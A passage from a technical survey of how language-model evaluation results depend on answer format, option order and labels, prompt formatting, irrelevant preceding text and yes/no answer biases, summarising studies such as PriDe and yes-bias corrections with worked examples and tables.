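A model that approved everything would have perfect consistency, so the test must make approval uninformative. For factual questions, Li and colleagues did this in three steps:

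1. The model writes one correct and one misleading answer. Asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, it might write "Walter" and "John".
2. The test presents both answers as options A and B in random order.
3. The model counts as consistent if it picks the answer that it originally offered as correct.

GPT-4 was consistent on 95.3% of factual questions, GPT-3.5 on 89.6% and Alpaca-30B, a smaller open model, on 79.9%. Choosing at random would score 50%. If GPT-4 chose at random whenever it did not identify its own answer, a score of 95.3% would mean that it identified its answer in about 91% of cases. The paper's headline figure of 76% for GPT-4 averages five tasks, including arithmetic and following a persona, so it understates consistency on facts.

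This measure applies to individual questions and, like pairwise agreement, doesn't depend on which answer is right. The test is easier than it may seem, because the model only has to choose its answer over one alternative that it has described as misleading.

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) treats the validator's verdict as the model's current "belief" about whether an answer is correct. By the paper's definition, a consistent model never writes an answer it would reject. It may still give a low probability to an answer it accepts if the question has many correct answers, such as a request for the name of a Scottish city.

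### The first token and the written answer

Even when the prompt is the same, the multiple-choice answer read from a model's token probabilities can differ from the one in its written reply. Many tests compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply. But an instruction-tuned model may begin with "Sure", and the test then compares letters that the model was unlikely to write at that point.

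In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) prompted models to answer with a single letter. They compared the letter that had the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its full reply. The table gives their results for MMLU.

| Model | Different answers | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
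| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

This study measured both the average difference in accuracy and how often the answers to individual questions differed. For Mixtral, the two accuracies are 0.4 points apart, but the answers differ on 9% of the questions. Some mismatches occur because the model refuses to answer. Llama 2 7B declined to answer any question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, although its first-token probabilities still gave a letter for each.

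A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that Gemma 7B's written answer did not match its first-token choice 56.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 50.8% in writing and 30.2% by first token. Gemma usually began its replies with "Answer:", so the letter came later. Reading the letter's probability at that later position helped only slightly. When the researchers added typing errors to the questions, the written answers of Gemma and Llama 2 changed less than their first-token choices. The written answers of Mistral 7B, which usually began with the letter, were no more stable than its first-token choices. Mistral also sometimes wrote that none of the options was correct, which a comparison of four letters can't record.

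These models are old, and the size of the mismatch may differ in newer ones. The problem remains whenever a model writes something before its answer, as reasoning models do.

### What a format gap implies about knowledge

A model that picks Edinburgh from a list as the place where Redpath died, but cannot produce it in free text, may still have stored some information about her. That information may be enough to rule out London and Paris but not to name the city. The model could also have picked Edinburgh because of a clue in the options or by a lucky guess. A correct choice or a failed free-text answer, taken alone, is therefore weak evidence of whether the model has stored the fact.

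The opposite pattern, a correct answer in free text and a wrong one in multiple choice, is more informative. If a model writes "Edinburgh" when asked for Scotland's capital but chooses Glasgow from a list, it is more likely to have been misled by a tempting option or to have mixed up the letters than to not know the answer, because free-text answers are harder to guess.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a test that investigates correct choices by deleting the correct option from some questions and letting the model reply that none fits. The false-answer rate is the share of these questions that the model answers anyway. The false-abstention rate is the share of intact questions that it declines to answer, which shows whether it says "none" too often. Suppose a model correctly chose Edinburgh from the full list. If it picks Glasgow when Edinburgh is removed, it may have chosen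 Edinburgh only as the best city available. If it replies that none fits, it has rejected the other cities but still hasn't shown that it could name Edinburgh unaided.

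## Option order, labels and incidental formatting

A model may choose option A because the answer is correct, because it comes first, or because it has the letter A. A tendency to choose an option for its place in the list is a position preference, and a tendency to choose it for its letter or symbol is a label preference. Ordinary multiple-choice tests can't separate these two preferences, because the first option always has the letter A.

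Suppose a tester asks two language models where Anne Redpath died, offering the same two cities in four different layouts. Neither model has any information about her. One always picks the option listed first, and the other always picks the option labelled A.

| First line | Second line | Model that prefers the first line | Model that prefers "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Edinburgh | B. London | A (Edinburgh) | A (Edinburgh) |
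| A. London | B. Edinburgh | A (London) | A (London) |
| B. Edinburgh | A. London | B (Edinburgh) | A (London) |
| B. London | A. Edinburgh | B (London) | A (Edinburgh) |

Both models answer "A" in the first two rows, but for different reasons. Swapping the cities shows that neither model responds to the content. Only swapping the letters, as in the last two rows, shows whether each model prefers the letter A or the first position. A model that answered from the correct fact would choose Edinburgh in every row.

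### Two studies from 2023

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. They used the correct answers to search for the option orders that gave each model its best and worst scores. On logic puzzles with three options, InstructGPT scored 64.0% in the original order, 24.6% in the worst and 98.7% in the best. GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the original order, 84.2% in the worst and 97.3% in the best. The gap between best and worst ranged from about 13 to 75 points across models and test sets.

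Randomly shuffling the options would change accuracy by much less than this gap. The gap is the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one order minus the share it answers correctly in every order, which is the equivalent of any-wording accuracy minus all-wordings accuracy. A model that always chose the first option would have a gap of 100 points, but it would score about 33% on three-option questions each time they were shuffled.

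Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). In one experiment, they moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter.

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
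| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

The favored letter differed from model to model. To test whether models were favoring the letter itself or its position, Zheng and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters so that any letter could label any line, but it fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. They concluded that label preference was the main cause.

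Removing the letters also changes the response format, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the label's effect. Unlike GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLaMA 30B and Falcon 40B still had a marked imbalance without letters, and the imbalance on MMLU grew slightly for two Llama 2 models. Position may matter more in long lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models increasingly chose early options as the list grew, even when the researchers reversed the numbering.

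### Dividing out the preference

Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction called PriDe, which doesn't require the correct answers. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to its general preference for that letter times its preference for the content beside it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a small random sample of the questions, such as 5%.
2. Ask each sampled question once per rotation of its options, so that every option appears once beside every letter.
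3. For each letter, average the log-probability over the rotations, then apply the softmax function. Each letter has appeared with the same contents, so what remains is the preference for the letter.
4. Average these preferences over the sample.
5. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by the preference for that letter, and choose the letter with the highest result.

For example, suppose a model prefers Edinburgh to London by 0.55 to 0.45, and the label A to the label B by 0.6 to 0.4. If Edinburgh is option A, multiplying the preferences gives 0.33 for A and 0.18 for B, which normalize to a probability of 0.65 for A. If London is option A, the products are 0.27 and 0.22, and A has a probability of 0.55, so the model answers "A" both times. Dividing the second pair of probabilities, 0.55 and 0.45, by the label preferences, 0.6 and 0.4, recovers the model's preference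 for Edinburgh.

With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe needs 15% more runs than asking each question once. Rotating the options of every question would take four times as many runs as asking once. Because the letters stay in their usual places, the estimated preference includes the effect of position, so PriDe corrects for both letter and position preferences without separating them.

### Why close calls change

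In the same example, moving an option from B to A multiplies its weight relative to the other option by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. However, the preference for A can only overturn a choice when the model favors one city by less than 1.5 to 1. If the model's preferences are 0.9 for Edinburgh and 0.1 for the other city, it chooses Edinburgh whether it is labeled A or B. Small effects of order, labels or formatting should therefore mostly change answers when the leading options are almost tied.

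Pezeshkpour and Hruschka offered a similar explanation, but their evidence for it was indirect. They asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions where reordering the options changed their answer. Without the same figure for stable questions, this doesn't show that the models were more uncertain about the unstable ones, because they might have answered yes for almost any question.

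Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, used models' probabilities to test whether flips concentrate on questions where the top two options are nearly tied. A question flips if the model chooses different content when the options are rotated. They tested 41 open-weight models and training checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. For a typical model, if one flipping question and one stable question are picked at random, the flipping question has the smaller gap between its top two options about 85% of the time. The pattern also held among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so it doesn't simply reflect accuracy. This is good evidence that flips concentrate on near-ties, though Ok and colleagues leave open whether the uncertainty causes them.

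Lists with 20 options give a similar result. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), when the answer changed, at least one of the two answers was among three leading candidates over 90% of the time, compared with the 28% expected if both were picked at random.

A general preference for certain letters explains only part of the instability. Ok and colleagues show that the unevenness of a model's letter choices, pooled over all rotations, is the product of two factors:

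unevenness of all choices = flip rate × unevenness of choices on flipping questions

A question whose answer doesn't flip adds one choice to each letter's total, so it can't make the totals uneven. Dividing out a general letter preference mainly lowered the second factor. It removed almost no real flips, which suggests that the preference for a letter or position varies from question to question. In the Redpath example, the correction does stop the flip, because the preference for A is the same for every question.

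Combining the probabilities from one option order and its reverse removed about a third of the changes in answer. However, for some of those questions, the resulting consistent answer was wrong.

### Order effects in newer models

Order effects persist in models from 2025 and 2026, and they differ greatly between models and tests. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that changing the order of options or the position of the correct answer moved reasoning models' scores on GPQA Diamond by more than five points in most cases. Five points is about ten of the benchmark's 198 questions. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-20B changed its answer on 2.5% to 6.4% of questions, depending on the category, when two options swapped places. Those questions test for social bias, so the rate may not carry over to factual ones.

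Position preferences can be larger when a model has little other information for choosing an answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* included a test that showed models only the answer options for legal questions. Moving the correct option through all four positions gave a spread in results of 0.528 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.085 for GPT-5.6.

Easy tests can hide order effects. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarizes a study by Tamba that tried every order of the options on four commercial models and could detect a position preference only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A model that gets nearly every question right has few questions where it is unsure enough for order to change its answer. High accuracy also limits how many answers can change with option order, because each question whose answer changes produces at least one wrong answer. With four options and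 95% average accuracy, at most 20% of questions can flip.

Order effects are probably smaller than in 2023 on tests where models have become much more accurate. But the recent studies use different questions and measures from the early ones, so they can't show how much of any improvement comes from weaker preferences and how much from fewer uncertain answers.

Newer models also give stable wrong answers. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with ten kinds of change, including reordered options, new labels and paraphrases. The error rate was about 6% where answers were highly consistent and 34% where they were not. But most answers were highly consistent, so that group still contained 60% of the errors.

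### Scoring with altered choices

Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, propose lowering a benchmark score when a model's correct answers don't survive changes to the options. They shuffle the options, replace a wrong one with "none of the above", or pair the right answer with a single wrong one. A five-option question has 26 such variants. The score combines ordinary accuracy with the share of questions that a model gets right in every variant:

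consistency index = 1 − (original accuracy − all-variants accuracy)

adjusted score = original accuracy × consistency index

| Model | Original accuracy | All-variants accuracy | Consistency index | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| MedLlama3 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.28 |

*Results on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.*

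All-variants accuracy separates GPT-4o from MedLlama3 far better than ordinary accuracy does. The consistency index is harder to interpret. For both MedLlama3 and BioMistral, all-variants accuracy is roughly a quarter of original accuracy, yet BioMistral's index is much higher because its original accuracy was lower and so could fall less. A model with an original accuracy of 0.10 and an all-variants accuracy of zero would have an index of 0.90.

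Cavalin and colleagues treat success in every variant as a sign of real knowledge. Succeeding in every variant is good evidence that a model isn't guessing randomly or simply favoring a position. But the correct option keeps the same text throughout, so a model could also succeed every time by recognizing a clue in the option's wording.

### Separators, spaces and capital letters

Changing a prompt's layout can alter scores even when the question and options stay the same. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied separators, spaces, capital letters and the numbering of options in 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. It called the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats the "spread".

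The widely cited maximum spread of 76 points comes from Llama 2 13B, a base model, with solved examples in the prompt. With ten formats per task, the median spread across tasks, models and numbers of examples was 7.5 points. With 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for a compressed version of Llama 2 70B, with maximums of 56.2 and 87.6. The extreme cases are therefore a poor guide to a typical task, but even the medians are large enough to affect comparisons between models.

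One model had to sort short passages into four classes. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would give about 25%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the 4.3%, and the colons must have pushed the model toward wrong classes.

Most single changes had a much smaller effect. Sclar and colleagues found that 11% of single changes moved accuracy by at least five points when they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, and 24% did when they required the written reply to begin with the expected answer. Part of the measured sensitivity therefore depends on the scoring method, as Hua and colleagues also found. Most of the tasks did not test factual recall.

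### Irrelevant text before a question

Irrelevant text can also change the answer to a question. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They ran each question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it, using ten different passages. The table shows results on a checked version of SimpleQA, with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level.

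| Model | Accuracy without the text | Average change | Average size of change per question | Average drop in the worst-affected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.8% | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.7% | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

*Changes are in percentage points. The last two columns subtract an estimate of resampling noise.*

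Mistral Large 3 lost only 1.8 points on average, partly because gains on some questions offset losses on others. In the worst-affected tenth of questions, its chance of a correct answer fell by about half. The figures for individual questions may understate the effect of any one passage, because they are averages over the ten passages, in which helpful and harmful effects can cancel out.

These results give weaker support to the idea that changes concentrate on questions the model is already unsure about. The researchers measured a question's uncertainty by how much its correctness varied between runs without the text. Uncertainty at first seemed strongly related to the size of the change, but the correlation was only 0.21 when they used separate runs to measure each. Uncertainty also did not predict whether the text would help or hurt. The affected questions differed almost completely from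 model to model, so a tester can't identify them from the questions alone.

Reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. When GPT-4.1 reasoned in steps before answering SimpleQA questions, the average size of the change fell from 3.1 to 1.7 points, and the drop in the worst-affected tenth shrank from 11.8 to 7.6 points. Almost all the changes that the researchers examined for GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA involved wrong facts, which longer reasoning can't always correct.

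## Yes/no and true/false questions

A model that answers "yes" when asked whether Anne Redpath died in Edinburgh may know where she died. It may also accept any claim about her, or just tend to say "yes". Four questions about the same fact can separate these possibilities:

| Question | Model that knows the fact | Model that always says "yes" | Model that accepts every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that Redpath died in Edinburgh? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
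| Is it true that Redpath died in London? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it false that Redpath died in Edinburgh? | No | Yes | No |
| Is it false that Redpath died in London? | Yes | Yes | No |

A model has a yes-bias if it answers "yes" more often than the facts warrant, and a no-bias if it answers "no" too often. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with whatever is asserted, even when agreeing means saying "no". Most tests can't tell a yes-bias from acquiescence because they contain only questions where agreeing means saying "yes".

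### Sensitivity to the facts and preference for an answer

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, define the bias as

yes-bias = (number of "yes" answers − number of "no" answers) / number of questions

The result is +1 for a model that always answers "yes" and −1 for one that always answers "no". The test set has to be balanced, with "yes" correct for half the questions. If "yes" were correct for 80% of them, a perfect model would score +0.6.

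On a balanced set, a model's yes-bias is its accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct minus its accuracy on questions where "no" is correct. Its sensitivity to the facts is the sum of the two accuracies minus 1, which equals how much more often it says "yes" when that is right than when it is wrong.

| Hypothetical model | Accuracy, "yes" correct | Accuracy, "no" correct | Average accuracy | Sensitivity | Yes-bias |
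|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | +1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Leans toward "yes" | 95% | 55% | 75% | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Has no preference | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.5 | 0 |

Average accuracy reflects sensitivity but doesn't reveal the bias. The model that leans toward "yes" scores 75%, although it does little better than chance when the right answer is "no". The average can be even more misleading on an unbalanced set. If "yes" is correct for 90% of the questions, a model with 95% accuracy on those and 20% on the rest scores 87.5% overall.

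A strong preference can also hide information the model has. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for every true claim and 0.7 for every false one. With greedy decoding it answers "yes" to every claim, so its measured sensitivity is zero. But counting only probabilities above 0.8 as "yes" would classify every claim correctly.

This distinction was central to a dispute about grammar. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether English sentences were grammatically correct. They reported a yes-bias and concluded that the models failed to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language Models Align with Human Judgments on Key Grammatical Constructions*. They compared matched pairs of sentences and found that models usually gave the grammatical one a higher probability. The two results are compatible,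 because a model can give the grammatical sentence a higher probability and still answer "yes" when asked about either one.

### Which way models lean

People tend to agree with statements in surveys, a tendency called acquiescence. By one estimate, the effect is about 10%. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for this and other survey effects in nine language models and found no consistent human-like pattern. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, points out that only 176 of the 2024 study's questions tested for acquiescence. Those questions also used phrases such as "wouldn't you say", which make the meaning of a "yes" unclear and can lead the respondent toward an answer.

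Bhatt and Ivanova asked neutrally worded questions about world knowledge instead of opinions. They tested 16 open-weight models, four each from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families, half base models and half instruction-tuned. One balanced set of questions asked about properties, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun or whether a trolley does. The other described a situation first, for example that Chao is making Yan's job easier, and then asked whether Chao is helping Yan. They took a model's answer to be whichever of "yes" and "no" had the higher total probability, counting each word with and without a space before it.

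The direction of the bias depended on the model family, the type of question and the prompt. When the prompt contained only the test item, all four families leaned toward "yes" on the property questions, but three leaned toward "no" on the situation questions. Adding an instruction and two solved examples changed MPT's slight yes-bias on the property questions to a no-bias. The instruction-tuned models were less biased than their base versions, by 0.04 to 0.17 on average.

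### Correcting the probabilities

If a model's preference for "yes" is constant, a tester can estimate it and remove it. Bhatt and Ivanova's more successful method uses 80% of a balanced set to calculate

c = ½ × (average log-probability of "yes" − average log-probability of "no")

For each remaining question, the method subtracts c from the log-probability of "yes" and adds c to that of "no". (The paper gives the opposite signs, probably by mistake, since they would double the bias.) Suppose the averages are −1.0 for "yes" and −2.0 for "no", so that c is 0.5. On a question where "yes" has −1.1 and "no" has −1.6, the uncorrected answer is "yes", but its lead of 0.5 is smaller than its average lead of 1.0. The corrected values are −1.6 and −1.1, so the answer becomes "no".

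This correction removed nearly all of the average bias on both test sets, with and without solved examples. That result is almost guaranteed on a balanced set, so accuracy is the more informative test. Accuracy rose by only about 1% to 7% in relative terms, so a constant lean toward one answer seems to explain a small part of these models' errors.

A second method estimated the preference from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model was given no question, much as Holtzman and colleagues divided out how common a string is. This method was unreliable. In one case it left almost half the bias in place, and in another it produced a bias about as large in the opposite direction. A model's bias on a set of questions evidently reflects more than a general preference for one word.

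The successful method needs access to probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. It also needs a set of similar questions known to be balanced, so someone who asks a single question can't use it.

### Do models prefer "no"?

Braun concluded that models are biased toward the word "no" in English, whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. He tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o on about 3,400 English questions on legal texts. He also tested them on German and Polish questions, where he found no clear pattern. In a neutral prompt, he asked the model to choose between two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". In other prompts, he asked for a "yes" or "no" to questions such as "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

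Replacing the neutral prompt with the plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. This increase shows a bias toward "no" only if the neutral prompt's answers were unbiased. That prompt always listed the affirmative option first, so a preference for the first option could have made negative answers too rare. Braun's detailed results allow the answers to be compared with the correct labels.

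| Model | "No"-equivalent answers, neutral prompt | "No" answers, yes/no question | Share of "yes" across the agree and disagree questions | Share of claims accepted across the same two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If every answer were correct* | *1,715* | *1,715* | *50%* | *49%* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 63% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 60% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 64% | 61% |
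| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 65% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 49% | 43% |

*English questions. The percentages are calculated from Braun's counts.*

With the neutral prompt, every model chose the second option too rarely, three of them by more than a thousand answers. The yes/no question brought four models closer to the correct count, though GPT-4o only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 still answered "no" too rarely, while the other three answered it too often. The percentage increases are therefore large partly because the models chose the second option so rarely with the neutral prompt.

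One task, deciding whether a contract clause limited a party's liability, accounts for between 72% and 123% of each model's net shift toward "no". (A figure above 100% means that the other tasks together shifted the other way.) The neutral prompt for this task offered the labels "Cap" and "Uncapped", and Mistral answered "Cap" for every clause, although this was right for only half of them. "Uncapped" is an odd description of a clause that doesn't deal with liability, so the labels may have caused some of the imbalance. On the plain yes/no version, four of the five models answered "no" too often, but all five answered "yes" too often when asked whether a sentence defined a term. Like Bhatt and Ivanova's models, they leaned in different directions on different questions.

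The agree and disagree questions test more directly whether a model favors a particular word. A model that always gives opposite answers to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" answers "yes" exactly half the time across the pair, whichever claims it accepts. Four of the models answered "yes" 60% to 65% of the time, and GPT-4o did so close to half the time. None markedly favored "no" on this test. Braun reached a different conclusion because he compared the number of "no" answers to the disagree question with the number of second-option answers to the neutral prompt. However, "no" to "Do you disagree?" corresponds to the first option.

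Mistral and Llama 3.3 70B leaned toward the word "yes" but also had a strong tendency to reject claims. That tendency is the opposite of acquiescence, and it differs from a bias toward the word "no". However, answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" involves a double negative, so some of these answers may come from models misreading the question. Braun's results do show that changing the form of a yes/no question can change many answers.

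### "No" as a default when knowledge is missing

A preference for one answer should have most room to act when a model doesn't know the right one. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this on seven sets of questions, including general trivia, medical research and questions that combine several facts. They first sorted the questions separately for each model:

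1. For sets with short answers, the model wrote an answer or replied "Unanswerable".
2. For sets of yes/no questions, it chose between a statement, the statement's negation and "I don't know". The researchers shuffled the options three times and kept only the questions that received a consistent choice.
3. They classified the model's knowledge as correct, incorrect or absent, where absent means that the model declined to answer.

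They then asked each question in a yes/no format, and again as a choice between two options that meant the same as "yes" and "no". The table shows accuracy when "yes" was correct minus accuracy when "no" was correct, so negative numbers indicate a bias toward "no".

| Model | Yes/no, correct knowledge | Yes/no, incorrect knowledge | Yes/no, absent knowledge | Two options, absent knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
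| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.10 | −0.31 | −0.64 | +0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.34 | −0.56 | −0.83 | −0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.15 | +0.06 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.16 |

*Averages over the seven sets, with no added context or reasoning.*

All four models leaned more toward "no" on questions they knew less about. GPT-4o had no measurable bias on questions it had answered correctly in the sorting step, but a clear bias toward "no" on those it had declined to answer. Song and colleagues describe answering "no" as a shortcut models take when they lack the relevant knowledge.

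Saying "no" can be a reasonable guess. Someone who knows nothing about Redpath should doubt that she died in London, because she could have died in many other cities. In these tests about half the claims were true, so a tendency to guess "no" counts as a bias. But this reasoning applies equally to the two-option format, in which Llama and GPT-4o leaned the other way, so the format must matter too.

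Song and colleagues measure the effect of the format as half the difference between a model's lean toward "no" in the yes/no format and its lean toward the negative option in the two-option format. Where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, this score was positive in 23 or 24 of 28 combinations of model and test set (the paper's text and detailed results differ by one). Where the model's knowledge was correct, the detailed results show a positive score in 22 of 28. The effect was larger where knowledge was absent. As in Braun's comparison, the score also depends on the baseline, here the two-option format. More than a third of GPT-4o's score for absent knowledge comes from its lean toward the affirmative option in that format.

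The finding that reasoning in steps worsens the bias also depends on the baseline. On questions where the models lacked the knowledge, reasoning moved GPT-4o's yes/no figure from −0.27 to −0.42, a real increase in bias. But Qwen's moved slightly toward zero, from −0.83 to −0.79, and its score rose only because its two-option answers changed. One example suggests how reasoning can produce a wrong "no". GPT-4o correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto. When it reasoned first, it named the author, wrote that there was no widely available information that he had studied there, and changed its answer.

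Giving models an "Unanswerable" option reduced their bias toward "no", but they also lost some correct answers. On questions where GPT-4o lacked the relevant knowledge, its bias fell from 0.27 to almost zero. On questions where the models' knowledge was correct, GPT-4o lost 7% of its correct "no" answers and Qwen lost 60%. Supplying a text with the relevant facts also reduced the bias, from 0.83 to 0.41 for Qwen and from 0.27 to 0.15 for GPT-4o.

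### A good average with a weak answer class

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on judging whether one statement follows from another. For example, if Savir will probably be at a party, it follows that he might be there, but not that he certainly will be. The questions came in affirmative forms such as "Is it true that…?" and negated forms such as "Is it false that…?" The researchers turned off the models' reasoning where possible.

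One study measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct, then scored the model by the lower of the two, called its "competence floor". A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of zero, and one that guesses at random has a floor of 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5.

| Model | Overall accuracy | "Yes" correct | "No" correct | "Yes" correct, affirmative questions only | "No" correct, affirmative questions only |
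|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.8% | 67.5% | 87.1% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.6% | 57.0% | 81.6% | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.1% | 74.3% | 64.2% | 99.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6% | 45.5% | 79.9% | 67.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 54.8% | 93.8% | 9.5% | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% | 49.5% | 46.9% | 44.5% | 50.4% |

Qwen 3 0.6B and Llama 3.1 8B look similarly weak on overall accuracy, but the floor separates them. Qwen 3 0.6B answers "yes" to almost everything, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has almost no preference for either answer but performs close to chance. Of the 29 models, 15 leaned toward "yes" and 14 toward "no".

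For the strongest models, most of the apparent bias comes from negated questions. Opus 4.7's accuracy was only 24.8% on negated questions about inferences that don't follow. On affirmative questions, its accuracy was nearly the same whether the right answer was "yes" or "no". The scoring of the negated questions is also doubtful. If all we know is that Savir might be at the party, we can't conclude that it's probable he will be there, or that it isn't. Yet the benchmark counts "yes" as the correct answer to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?", though a careful model could reasonably say "no".

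This objection doesn't fully explain the weaker models' results. On affirmative questions, only ten of the 29 models scored above 50% for both answers, and Qwen 3 0.6B still said "yes" nearly every time. Because all these questions supply their own premises, the results concern reasoning and the handling of negation, not how often a yes-bias would make the same models get a fact wrong.

### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

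A "yes" answer combines a word, a place in the list of permitted answers and an affirmative verdict, and a preference for any of the three can produce the same bias. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) varied each one independently to separate their effects. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas in 23 configurations, most of which differed in how much reasoning they allowed. The main results cover 18 of the dilemmas.

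Each dilemma has two possible courses of action. The prompt asks "Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?" about one of them. A model with a consistent view should give opposite answers. For each pair of questions, Huang calculates two quantities:

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

Here p₊ is the probability that the model endorses the course in the "approve" question, where "yes" means endorsement, and p₋ is the probability that it does so in the "oppose" question, where "no" means endorsement. The calculations are the same as for sensitivity and yes-bias, except that a dilemma has no agreed correct answer. A model that answers "no" to both questions has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so its bias is −1.

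To separate the word from its position, half the prompts ask for "yes or no" and half for "no or yes". A preference for the word "yes" affects both versions in the same way. A preference for the first position favors "yes" in one and "no" in the other. This gives

word term = ½ × (bias with "yes" first + bias with "no" first)

position term = ½ × (bias with "yes" first − bias with "no" first)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, meaning it answered "no" to almost every question. This bias was the sum of a word term of −0.70 and a position term of −0.21. When "no" came first, the position term changed sign, so the bias was −0.70 + 0.21, or −0.49. The model tended to answer "no" and, less strongly, to choose whichever answer came last.

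This design still can't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the affirmative verdict, so Huang replaced the words with letters, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. The prompts varied the verb, which letter meant yes, and the order of the letters, making eight combinations. Averaging over them cancels any preference for a letter or a position. It leaves the model's stance and verdict attachment, which is a preference for the affirmative verdict whether the question asks about approving or opposing.

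| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bias with "yes" first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Word term | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position term | −0.21 | about −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, measured with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |

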